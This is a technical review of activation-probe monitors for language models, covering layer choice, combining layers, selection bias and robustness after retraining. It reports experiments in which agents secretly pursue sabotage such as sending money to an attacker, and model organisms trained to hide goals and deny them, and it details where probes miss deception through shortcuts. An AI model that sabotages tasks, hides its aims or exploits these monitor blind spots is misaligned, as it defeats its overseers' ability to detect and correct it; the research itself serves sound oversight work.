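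A probe can have blind spots and still be the best detector available. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared a probe with monitors that read text, using realistic simulated tasks in which AI agents had opportunities for sabotage. For each of the three models the agents ran on (Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3), the probe had a higher AUROC than every other monitor and caught more sabotage at a 1% false-alarm rate.

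To show that a monitor missed scheming because of the layer it read, investigators would need stored activations from the incident, separate evidence that the model was scheming, and a detector at another layer whose threshold they had fixed before the incident. A high score found afterwards at another layer could be a false alarm. If detectors at 80 layers each had a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, 55% of innocent transcripts would set off at least one.

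## Reading several layers at once

A monitor that reads several layers does not depend on picking the right layer. It still has to combine the readings into a single verdict, and how it combines them affects what it can detect and how many false alarms it raises.

### Three ways to combine layers

The simplest design fits a separate probe at each of *n* layers and averages the scores:

*s* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub>)/*n*

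Each probe learns from only one layer, and all the scores have equal weight. A layer where the property can't be read adds only noise.

Another design joins the activations from several layers end to end and fits one classifier to them. Six layers of 4,096 numbers each give it 24,576 inputs. If the classifier is linear, its score is still the total of a weighted sum from each layer, but training sets all the weights together. The classifier can therefore give more weight to informative layers and use one layer to cancel noise in another. Suppose layer 12 contains the concept plus noise from the topic of conversation, while layer 20 contains only that noise. A classifier fitted to layer 20 alone can't detect the concept, but one fitted to both layers can subtract layer 20 from layer 12 and recover the concept exactly.

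The most flexible design is a small neural network that applies attention across layers, and often across tokens too, so it can respond to combinations that no weighted sum captures. Suppose the bit that the model holds to be true can be read only at layer 12, and the bit it is about to state can be read only at layer 30. The statement is a lie if the two bits differ, so detecting lies again requires an exclusive-or. Averaged linear probes and a joined linear probe both have an AUROC of 0.5 for lies, but a small network can compare the bits and detect every lie. As with any more powerful probe, that success would not show that the model itself represents lying.

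### What more layers can gain

Suppose a monitor has a detector at each of six layers and raises an alarm if any one of them does. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, the monitor's rate is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

To bring the total false-alarm rate back to 1%, each of the six detectors needs a stricter threshold that lowers its own rate to about 0.17%, which makes it miss more real cases. If the detectors always made the same errors, the total would stay at 1% without stricter thresholds, but the five extra layers would add nothing.

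Averaging the scores avoids the extra false alarms and reduces noise. If the noise at each layer has a standard deviation *σ*, and the noise at any two layers has a correlation *ρ*, the noise in the average is

*σ* × √[(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*]

Averaging probe scores from six layers reduces the standard deviation of the error by 59% compared with one layer if the layers' errors are independent, but by only 4% if they correlate at 0.9. Suppose the mean scores for lies and truths differ by two standard deviations at every layer, which gives a single probe an AUROC of 0.921. The average of six would reach 0.9997 with independent errors and 0.930 with a correlation of 0.9. High correlations are likely, because each layer adds its output to a residual stream that already contains the noise from earlier layers.

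Most of the benefit must therefore come from coverage, a better chance that the monitor reads a layer where the property is readable. The next example compares ways of using six layers, with thresholds set so that each way has a total false-alarm rate of 1%. In this example, lies and truths differ by three standard deviations at the layers where lies are readable and not at all elsewhere, and the noise is independent between layers.

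| Monitor | Lies detected if readable at one layer of six | Lies detected if readable at all six |
|---|---|---|
| The right layer alone | 75% | 75% |
| One layer picked at random | 13% | 75% |
| Average of six scores | 14% | Nearly 100% |
| Alarm if any of six detectors fires | 53% | 99% |

When only one layer is informative, averaging works hardly better than picking a layer at random, because five uninformative scores dilute the useful one. An alarm that any single layer can trigger works much better. The right-hand column overstates how well both methods work because it assumes that the noise in each layer is independent. If the noise had a correlation of 0.9 between layers, averaging would detect 79% of lies, little more than one layer does.

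A joined classifier could learn to rely on the one informative layer if its training examples include lies that are readable there. But it will ignore a layer that didn't help it classify those examples, even if a new type of lie is readable only at that layer.

### Neighbouring layers in a study of hallucination

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured what averaging adds in practice. They studied hallucination, in which a model presents false or unsupported statements as fact. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters read correct and incorrect answers from three public datasets, and probes classified the activations at the last token. Their method, LayerMix, has three steps:

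1. Fit a probe at every layer and score it by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing.
2. Keep the layers with the highest scores, five by default.
3. Fit a new probe at each of these layers on all the training data, and average the outputs.

The average AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and dataset were as follows.

| Layers read | AUROC |
|---|---|
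| Best one | 0.952 |
| Best three | 0.952 |
| Best five | 0.954 |
| Best seven | 0.953 |
| Best ten | 0.952 |
| All, averaged | 0.944 |
| Middle one | 0.941 |
| Last one | 0.918 |

Reading three, five or seven layers instead of the best single layer changes the average by at most 0.002. The best layers are usually neighbours, such as layers 17 to 21 of 28 in one Qwen2.5-7B case, so their errors should be similar. If the five layers were equally accurate and their noise were normally distributed, a rise from 0.952 to 0.954 would imply a correlation of about 0.97 between their errors. The true correlation is probably somewhat lower, because four of the five layers are slightly less accurate than the best.

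Lee and colleagues present LayerMix as a way to match the best layer without knowing in advance which it is. LayerMix beats the middle layer by 0.013 and the best single layer beats it by 0.011, so most of the improvement comes from choosing layers well rather than from using several. The scoring step that selects five layers could just as easily select one.

When the team in this study chose five layers for their diversity instead of their accuracy, the AUROC fell to 0.944. This is unsurprising, because they trained and tested each probe on the same kind of data, and one region of the network was clearly the best for that data. Diversity should matter more when a monitor is used on cases unlike its training data. For example, Szablewski and colleagues found that steering revealed one planted quirk best at a middle layer and another best at the late layers.

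The more elaborate designs did worse than a single good probe. A linear classifier on an early, a middle and a late layer joined together scored 0.870. It could have matched the middle layer's own probe by giving the other two layers no weight, so it probably scored lower because it fitted too many weights to too few examples. CLAP, a small network with attention across all the layers, scored 0.928.

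Lack of data may explain CLAP's result as well. It trailed LayerMix by 0.046 on the smallest dataset (4,135 examples), by 0.022 on the next (5,848) and by 0.009 on the largest (20,000). The datasets also differ in content, so these three results are only weak evidence for this explanation. Still, a network with many more parameters would be expected to need more examples.

### Six layers in a monitor for sabotage

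The probes in *Telling FIBS* had far more training data. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that contradicts something already established in the conversation or a well-known fact. All their probes read the same six layers, at relative depths of 0.30, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.90. They compared four designs:

- **LinearEnsemble** averages six linear probes, one per layer.
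- **MLPEnsemble** averages six small neural networks, one per layer, each with 256 hidden units.
- **EFC** (early-fusion covariance) joins the six layers at each token and compresses the result to 64 numbers. It classifies the text by the averages of these numbers over the tokens and by how they vary together.
- **The axial probe** is a small transformer. It compresses each activation to 256 numbers, then alternates four times between attention across tokens and attention across layers.

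Alternating keeps the axial probe's computation manageable. With 1,000 tokens and six layers, each round compares about 6 million pairs of activations, rather than the 36 million needed if every activation attended to every other.

The main test used SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and computing tasks for AI agents. The agent always had an ordinary task, and in half of the runs it also had instructions to pursue a hidden one, such as sending money to an attacker's account. Each agent completed 50 runs in each of 14 scenarios. After every step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and had the model process the answers "No." and "Yes." separately. The suspicion score for that step was the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers.

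The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gain can't be credited to the layers alone, because the training set was unusually large and varied and the added question asks the model to review its own conduct. EFC and the axial probe also read every token of the question and answer, while the two averaging designs read only the last token of the answer. All four designs read the same six layers, so comparing them can't show how well a single layer would have done.

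The ranking of the designs depended on the model. In the next table, validation AUROC was measured on examples held out from the training data, after a shorter training run. For the averaging designs, it is the mean over six single-layer probes. The detection rate is the share of steps from the start of the hidden task onwards that are flagged, at a threshold that flags 1% of innocent steps.

| Design | Kimi K3: validation AUROC | Kimi K3: detection rate | Nemotron-3 Ultra: validation AUROC | Nemotron-3 Ultra: detection rate |
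|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | 0.923 | 16.4% | 0.969 | 45.6% |
| MLPEnsemble | 0.917 | 30.5% | 0.982 | 39.2% |
| EFC | 0.999 | 64.5% | 0.998 | 29.1% |
| Axial | 0.999 | 61.2% | 0.999 | 29.9% |

On Kimi K3, the designs that process the layers together caught about four times as many steps as LinearEnsemble. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, they caught about a third fewer than LinearEnsemble, although they had done better on the held-out training examples. A near-perfect validation score therefore did not predict which design would work best on a new kind of misconduct. The researchers set the thresholds using innocent steps from the test, which a deployed monitor could not do, so the detection rates are somewhat inflated.

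In a separate test, a hint led models to give an answer they did not believe, and EFC and the axial probe consistently did better than the averaging designs. The researchers recommend these two designs because of this result and the results on Kimi K3. Both also read more tokens, so the result does not show that attention across layers caused the improvement.

A much simpler method sometimes matched the axial probe. The researchers tested eight model organisms, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model whether its denial was truthful and used the probabilities it assigned to the two replies as a lie detector. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the axial probe, which has more than 7 million parameters. At least for these models, most of the signal was available at the output once the researchers asked whether the denial was truthful.

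### The layers that production monitors read

Google and Anthropic have both developed probes for production use, but these detect harmful requests, not deception. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from a single layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In describing the set-up, they state that the layer came from the middle of the model but do not give a reason. The results informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

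The main difficulty was finding a harmful request in a very long prompt. The team trained the probes mostly on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that hid an attack among whole code repositories. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks. Another probe read the same layer but took weighted averages over ten-token windows and used the highest, and it missed only 3%. As with averaging over layers in the earlier example, averaging over tokens failed because many uninformative scores diluted a few informative ones.

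Memory may be one practical reason to read a single layer. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations did not fit in their processors' memory. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, stored at two bytes each, a million-token prompt produces about 8 gigabytes of activations per layer, or about 49 gigabytes for six layers. A trained probe can process activations as the model produces them, so memory is mainly a problem during training.

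Anthropic first tested designs that use less compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes on intermediate activations performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no additional compute. Retraining only the model's final layer as a detector worked better than the probes and outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

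A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses a linear probe on the combined activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse.

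This comparison is the most direct evidence that reading more layers can help, because it varies the number of layers within one design. Its result differs from that of the hallucination study, in which adding layers beyond the best few reduced accuracy. One possible reason is that Anthropic's probe learned a weight for every input, while the hallucination study's all-layer version weighted good and bad layers equally. Another is that the attacks were deliberately varied attempts to evade detection, so different layers may have been useful for detecting different attacks.

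*Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports that a probe's errors are more independent of a separate text classifier's errors than two text classifiers' errors are of each other. By the noise formula, combining detectors helps more when their errors are less correlated, so adding a text classifier may help a monitor more than adding neighbouring layers. The production system, which combines several such techniques, needs one-fortieth of the computing power of Anthropic's baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic, according to the paper's abstract.

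### Misleading training data

Reading more layers does not correct for misleading training data. Averaging the probes from different layers partly cancels their random errors, but it does not remove a shortcut they have all learned, such as detecting a hesitant tone that appears in all the false statements. A single classifier trained on the joined layers, or a small network, can also reduce its training error by using the shortcut, and it has more parameters with which to fit it.

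The hallucination study shows that a learned direction can be specific to the data it was trained on. Lee and colleagues compared the directions that separated correct from incorrect answers in their three datasets. The average cosine similarity between datasets was about 0.12, while directions from two halves of one dataset, split by question category, had a similarity of 0.85. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probes trained and tested on supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.943. The direction from the supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477, about chance, on answers the model had written itself. Since LayerMix trains every probe on the same supplied answers, averaging five probes would probably not have solved this problem.

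Anthropic describes a similar hypothesis, that lie detectors learn the wrong features when trained on lies the model did not produce itself. The results of *Telling FIBS* suggest that such training data can still work if it is plentiful and varied enough. Almost none of the training transcripts came from the probed models, yet the probes detected misconduct in those models' own actions. On the three largest models, detection kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, while the probes read the same six layers throughout.

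## How to justify the choice of layer

Reading several layers makes the choice of any one layer less important, but researchers still have to justify which layers they read, and their justification limits what they can conclude.

| Reason for the choice | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Convention, such as the middle layer | The property is readable there | Whether it is more readable elsewhere |
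| Best score on validation data | The probe should do about as well on new data of the same kind | Whether it works on other kinds of data |
| Best score on test data | The layer is worth testing again | How well it does on new data |
| Largest causal effect | Changing the activations there changes behaviour | Whether it is a good layer to read |

Convention can justify the choice of layer. A researcher who always reads the middle layer has not used the scores to choose it, so the reported score has no selection bias. This convention loses some accuracy. In the hallucination study, the middle layer had an AUROC 0.013 below that of the five-layer average. Lee and colleagues estimate that closing this gap would cut false alarms by 15 to 20% for a detector that catches 90% of hallucinations.

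Researchers can choose a layer using validation data, which are examples set aside for such choices. Bajwa and Poesio chose theirs using only their training set, so the choice could not inflate their scores on the evaluation sets. They searched with a difference-of-means probe because it is quick to compute. The best layer for that probe may not be the best for other types, so they also checked the layer-by-layer curve for logistic regression.

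### How much the best score overstates accuracy

Suppose a researcher tests 40 layers that all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of the 40 errors will on average be 2.16 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.043. The researcher will therefore report an accuracy of about 0.84 for a layer that scored highest by chance.

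Errors at different layers are rarely independent, because researchers score every layer on the same examples. If the errors at any two layers have a correlation *ρ*, the average excess is

*σ* × √(1 − *ρ*) × *c*(*n*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the error and *c*(*n*) is the average of the largest of *n* independent standard normal values. With a correlation of 0.9, the excess for 40 layers falls from 0.043 to about 0.014. The part of the error that all layers share moves every score equally, so it doesn't affect which layer wins.

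The number of layers matters less than the size of the test set. Doubling the number of layers from 40 to 80 raises *c*(*n*) only from 2.16 to 2.43, while cutting the test set to a quarter of its size doubles *σ* and so doubles the excess.

The largest measured effects come from models that process EEG, electrical signals recorded from the scalp. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, fitted probes at every stage of six such models. They used three datasets and both trained and random weights, for a total of 36 cases. In each case they compared the best test score at any layer with the test score at the layer that had the best validation score. The difference averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191.

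Most of that average comes from the smallest dataset. The mean difference was 0.075 on a test of Alzheimer's disease with 159 recordings from four people, but 0.016 and 0.011 on two tests of imagined movement with 1,152 and 2,600 recordings. Some of the difference may also be real, because the layer that works best for the people in the validation set may not work best for those in the test set.

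Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data reversed the conclusion in nine of the 36 cases. An intermediate layer chosen on test data seemed to beat the output layer, but the layer chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below it. For one model on the Alzheimer's data, an apparent advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. Choosing on test data almost guarantees an apparent advantage because the output layer is one of the candidates, so the highest-scoring layer can never score below it.

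Language-model studies have found much smaller effects. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), Acharya, Rimal and colleagues probed 12 layers in each of 16 models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, with 800 examples per task. The best layer's accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than that of a layer chosen on separate data, depending on the task. Lee and colleagues found a bias of at most 0.010 in their hallucination probes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports differences of +0.005 and −0.026 for two models, but it describes a search over the number of dimensions in the probe, so these figures provide little evidence about layers.

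Selection bias therefore makes small differences between layers unreliable, but it rarely justifies dismissing a large effect. For example, to find the original evaluation-awareness probe, Nguyen and colleagues built 480 probes, one for each combination of six question sets and 80 layers, and picked the best probe from each set by its score on the same 400 benchmark prompts. An AUROC of 0.816 on that many prompts has a standard error of about 0.02. Even if all 80 layers were equally good and their errors independent, choosing the best would add only about 0.05, much less than the 0.23 by which the probe beat ranking the prompts by length.

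Nested cross-validation removes this bias without needing a separate validation set:

1. Divide the data into five parts and set one aside.
2. Use only the other four parts to compare layers, by cross-validation, and choose one.
3. Fit a probe at that layer on the four parts and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and average the five scores.

If the chosen layer varies widely between rounds, the data do not identify a single best layer. Related examples have to stay in the same part of the data. Acharya and colleagues kept all questions about one word together, because a probe could otherwise do well by recognizing words it had already seen.

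Repeating the search five times would take only a few minutes of computing, because Lee and colleagues scored every layer on 5,000 examples in about 30 seconds on one GPU.

### When clean validation gives a bad layer

Nested cross-validation gives a fair estimate of performance on data like the training data. A shortcut that works on those data will work just as well on the held-out part, so the best layer may be the one where the shortcut is easiest to read.

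In their lie-detector tests on Llama 3.3 70B, von Klinski and colleagues twice replaced a very early layer chosen by their usual rule with a later one. The rule picks the earliest layer with the best score on held-out training data. It chose layer 4 for Apollo Research's probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, but they used layer 22. For a second Apollo design, which used the single question "Are you being deceptive?" answered yes and no, they moved the probe from layer 5 to layer 36.

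Both replacements were the layers that did best on a separate dataset of deceptive role-play. The team published the scores on five tests at both depths.

Two tests used answers that the model gave either as itself or as a character with false beliefs, such as a medieval physician. In the first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed which answers were false. In the second, both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. The other three tests set truth against something that often accompanies it:

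- **Likelihood:** earlier rounds of a game reward false answers, so the model is more likely to give another false one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 is 13. The false answer matches that belief.
- **Compliance:** the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer uses round ones, and the false answer follows the instruction.

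| Probe and layer | Own prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions, layer 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions, layer 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Single question, layer 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| Single question, layer 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

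The instruction probe detected little at layer 4. Moving it to layer 22 helped a lot when the prompt gave away the label, but not when both answers had the same prompt. The compliance score also fell from chance to 0.170, so the probe at layer 22 mostly scores obeying an instruction as honest.

The single-question probe also gave stronger signals at the later layer, but their direction changed from test to test. It ranked all or nearly all pairs correctly on compliance but every pair backwards on persona belief, so no choice of sign would make it work on both.

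Other probes failed the compliance test at many depths. The layers selected for the study's ten probes, including the two replacements, ranged from 18 to 36. Eight of the nine earlier designs, at layers 18 to 34, scored between 0.032 and 0.393 on compliance. The team did not publish these tests for every layer, so a better layer could exist, but a slightly higher or lower one would probably not have fixed the problem.

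Changing the training data did fix the problem. Von Klinski and colleagues read two of the probes at the same layer, 20. One was trained on true and false statements in a chat format and scored 0.105 on compliance. The other was also trained on examples in which the prompt ordered the model to give the wrong answer, and it scored 1.000. That perfect score is unsurprising, because its training was designed to remove this shortcut. The second probe's 0.976 on the shared-prompt test is better evidence of a real improvement, because that test used characters and topics absent from its training.

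The spread in selected layers is also a reason not to treat a validation peak as the place where a model represents lying. Two probes had almost the same training data, and their instructions differed mainly in whether they used the word "untruthful" or "dishonest". The selection rule gave layer 34 for one and layer 4 for the other. The probes differed mainly in fitting method, with one using the direction in which paired activations differed most and the other using logistic regression.

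The team departed from its rule by replacing layers 4 and 5 after seeing what the rule produced, but it did not use its own test results to pick the new layers. The replacement is easy to defend because the paper criticizes these probes, and they failed even with a change meant to help them. A developer who made the same change to promote a probe would need to test the probe again on data not used in the decision.

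### How the selection rule can change a finding

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, fitted probes to detect wrong answers to textbook-style medical exam questions. They tested the probes on other facts, worded as textbook questions, patients' questions, clinical notes and casual messages. When they used the test scores to choose the best layer for each style, the average AUROC was 0.095 lower in the other styles than in textbook style. When they chose one layer using only textbook-style data, the drop was 0.160. The larger figure is more realistic, because a monitor in use has to read a layer chosen beforehand.

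The rule for choosing a layer also affects the study's comparison of style changes with dataset changes. Mishra and colleagues report that AUROC fell by 0.21 on one new exam dataset and 0.12 on another, and describe the first as roughly twice the loss from a change of style. But they kept the textbook layer for the new datasets and picked a new layer for each style. If the textbook layer is used for both, the loss from a change of style is 0.16, which is between the two dataset losses, so changing the dataset is no longer clearly worse than changing the style.

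Sometimes the validation data contain too few examples of the behaviour to identify a layer. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, chose layers by a probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on unsafe responses and its accuracy on all others. Each model generated 2,560 validation responses, but only two of the Qwen model's were unsafe, and both came from the same family of scenarios. Detecting one more of those two would raise balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points. When the researchers resampled the data to estimate uncertainty, about 35% of the samples contained no unsafe response. They correctly kept the final test data out of the choice, but that does not make up for having only two unsafe examples.

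### What each kind of claim needs

To claim that a detector works, researchers need to test it on data unlike the training data, and they can't use the same test data to choose the layer. They therefore need at least two new datasets, one for choosing the layer and one for the final score. The most useful datasets are those where a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer, as in the compliance test.

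Passing several such tests still doesn't prove that a probe detects lies, because each test can rule out only the shortcut it was built to expose. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.990 on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' shortcut tests, but 0.171 when true and false answers had the same character's prompt.

A causal claim about a layer requires an intervention at that layer. Picking the layer with the largest effect also introduces selection bias, so researchers should choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

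The hardest claim to support is that a model has no hidden aim, because the auditor has to show that the method would have found one. The usual way is to plant such an aim in other copies of the model, run the method on them at the same layers and with the same threshold, and count how many it catches.

Suppose the method catches all 60 planted cases. If its true miss rate were *m*, the chance of catching all 60 would be (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is 4.9%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. With three misses in 60, the bound rises to about 12%. To lower the bound to 1%, the method would have to catch all of 299 planted cases.

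The bound applies only to cases like the planted ones. It also assumes that the 60 cases are independent, which such cases rarely are. If an auditor trains 12 models with each of five methods, the 60 successes count as only five when judging whether the inspection would work on a model trained with a sixth method, and the bound rises to 45%. This matters because Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method strongly affected how easily inspections could detect the same quirk. An auditor who used planted cases to choose the layer needs new ones to estimate the miss rate.

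Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, illustrate how little a small planted set can establish. They looked for cases in which several tasks use the same internal information, and chose their layers on validation data before testing. To check the method, they built 16 small transformers with four known internal designs. The method identified 14 correctly without access to the labels. It wrongly reported a shared design in one of the 12 networks that had none. That is an error rate of 8%, but with so few networks, the true rate could be as high as 34%. The team had set a tolerance of 5% and acknowledges that it can't claim to have met it.

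### Layer curves and fixed choices

Publishing the score at every layer requires almost no extra resources, because the model computes all its layers anyway. For 5,000 examples, one token position and 80 layers of 8,192 numbers each, the activations take up about 6.6 gigabytes. A curve of the scores shows whether the chosen layer is an isolated peak or part of a plateau. In the medical study, a median of eight layers were statistically indistinguishable from the best one, even though the team probed only every second layer. In such a case, reporting a range of layers is more accurate than reporting a single layer.

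Researchers who test every layer also need a significance test that accounts for the number of layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted probes with 8,192 inputs to 100 examples, few enough that a probe can fit them perfectly even if there is no real signal. To see how well the procedure scored by chance, the researchers shuffled the labels and reran the procedure 200 times at each layer. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. A researcher who tests 20 layers and divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 20 needs a p-value below 0.0025, so 200 shuffles are not enough. Researchers can avoid running more shuffles by applying each shuffle to all the layers, recording the highest score across layers, and comparing the real best score with those 200 highest scores.

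Fixing the layer in advance avoids selection bias, but the chosen layer may be a poor one. A small pilot study can reduce that risk. Natarajan and colleagues first found that the choice among layers 20, 25 and 31 mattered little, then used layer 20 in all their later experiments. A plan that specifies a selection rule instead of a layer should also state what to do if the rule gives an implausible answer. With such a provision, Von Klinski and colleagues could have changed layers 4 and 5 without departing from their plan.

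### Untrained models as a control

A probe can succeed because of the input's wording or the network's architecture rather than anything the model has learned. One way to check is to repeat the measurement on a copy of the model with random weights.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added a vector to the activations of one sentence out of nine, then trained a probe to identify that sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. The probe was right 99.1% of the time in the trained OLMo 3 32B model and 37.2% of the time in the untrained version. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time, and shuffling the labels gave 11.3%, so that control alone would not have shown how much of the signal exists without training.

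The untrained model needs its own layer sweep. Rubin and colleagues used layer 24 for their main result, which they acknowledge choosing after seeing a wider set of results. With a weaker added vector, the best layer for reading the untrained model was layer 60 of 64. A control at layer 24 alone could therefore have understated how much can be read from the untrained model.

In the EEG study, an untrained control explained most of an intermediate layer's advantage. One model's best layer beat its output layer by 0.202 on a test of imagined movement, even when the layer was chosen on validation data. The advantage was still 0.183 when the model had random weights. Jeon and colleagues also found that two versions of the same model with different random weights differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115, so one untrained copy is not enough to judge small effects.

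The same control works for features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested 175 candidate features in untrained networks. None met the study's threshold in the Qwen or Gemma networks, but 11 did in the Mistral network.

Using an untrained model as a control requires another sweep but no new training or labels. A control that takes even less work is a classifier given the input words and no activations. Acharya and colleagues used several such classifiers, including one based on a word's length. When the prompt did not ask for a word's last letter, much of the information about it seemed to remain if the baseline was simple guessing, but it largely disappeared if the baseline was the word-based classifiers. Both controls would help with the early peaks in evaluation awareness, where wording is the most likely explanation. Neither would catch the compliance shortcut, because that depends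 on the model having learned what following an instruction means.

### Checking again after retraining

A well-chosen layer and probe can stop working when the developer updates the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties, such as harmful requests and private information, at six layers of two models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters. Duan then changed the models without retraining the probes. Fine-tuning reduced the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did so in about 2%.

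The information usually remained in the activations after fine-tuning. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the 42 cases that Duan checked. Fine-tuning had mostly changed the direction that a probe needs, so it makes sense to refit the probe before searching for another layer. Fine-tuning also damaged probes at most of the six depths, so reading a different layer would not reliably have avoided the problem. Duan did not test whether the best layer itself had moved.

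A repair without labels may be enough to restore probes after a model update. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, learned a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the original probes to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient standard that required recovering only half of the loss or reaching an AUROC of 0.70. Recovery usually exceeded that standard. For example, probes for private information returned to AUROCs between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

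After a model is updated, a developer who has kept the labelled data can refit a probe and repeat a layer sweep in minutes. Renewing a claim that a trait is absent takes much more work, because planted cases made from the old model don't show what the method would miss in the new one. The developer has to plant the traits again in copies of the updated model and count again how many the method misses.
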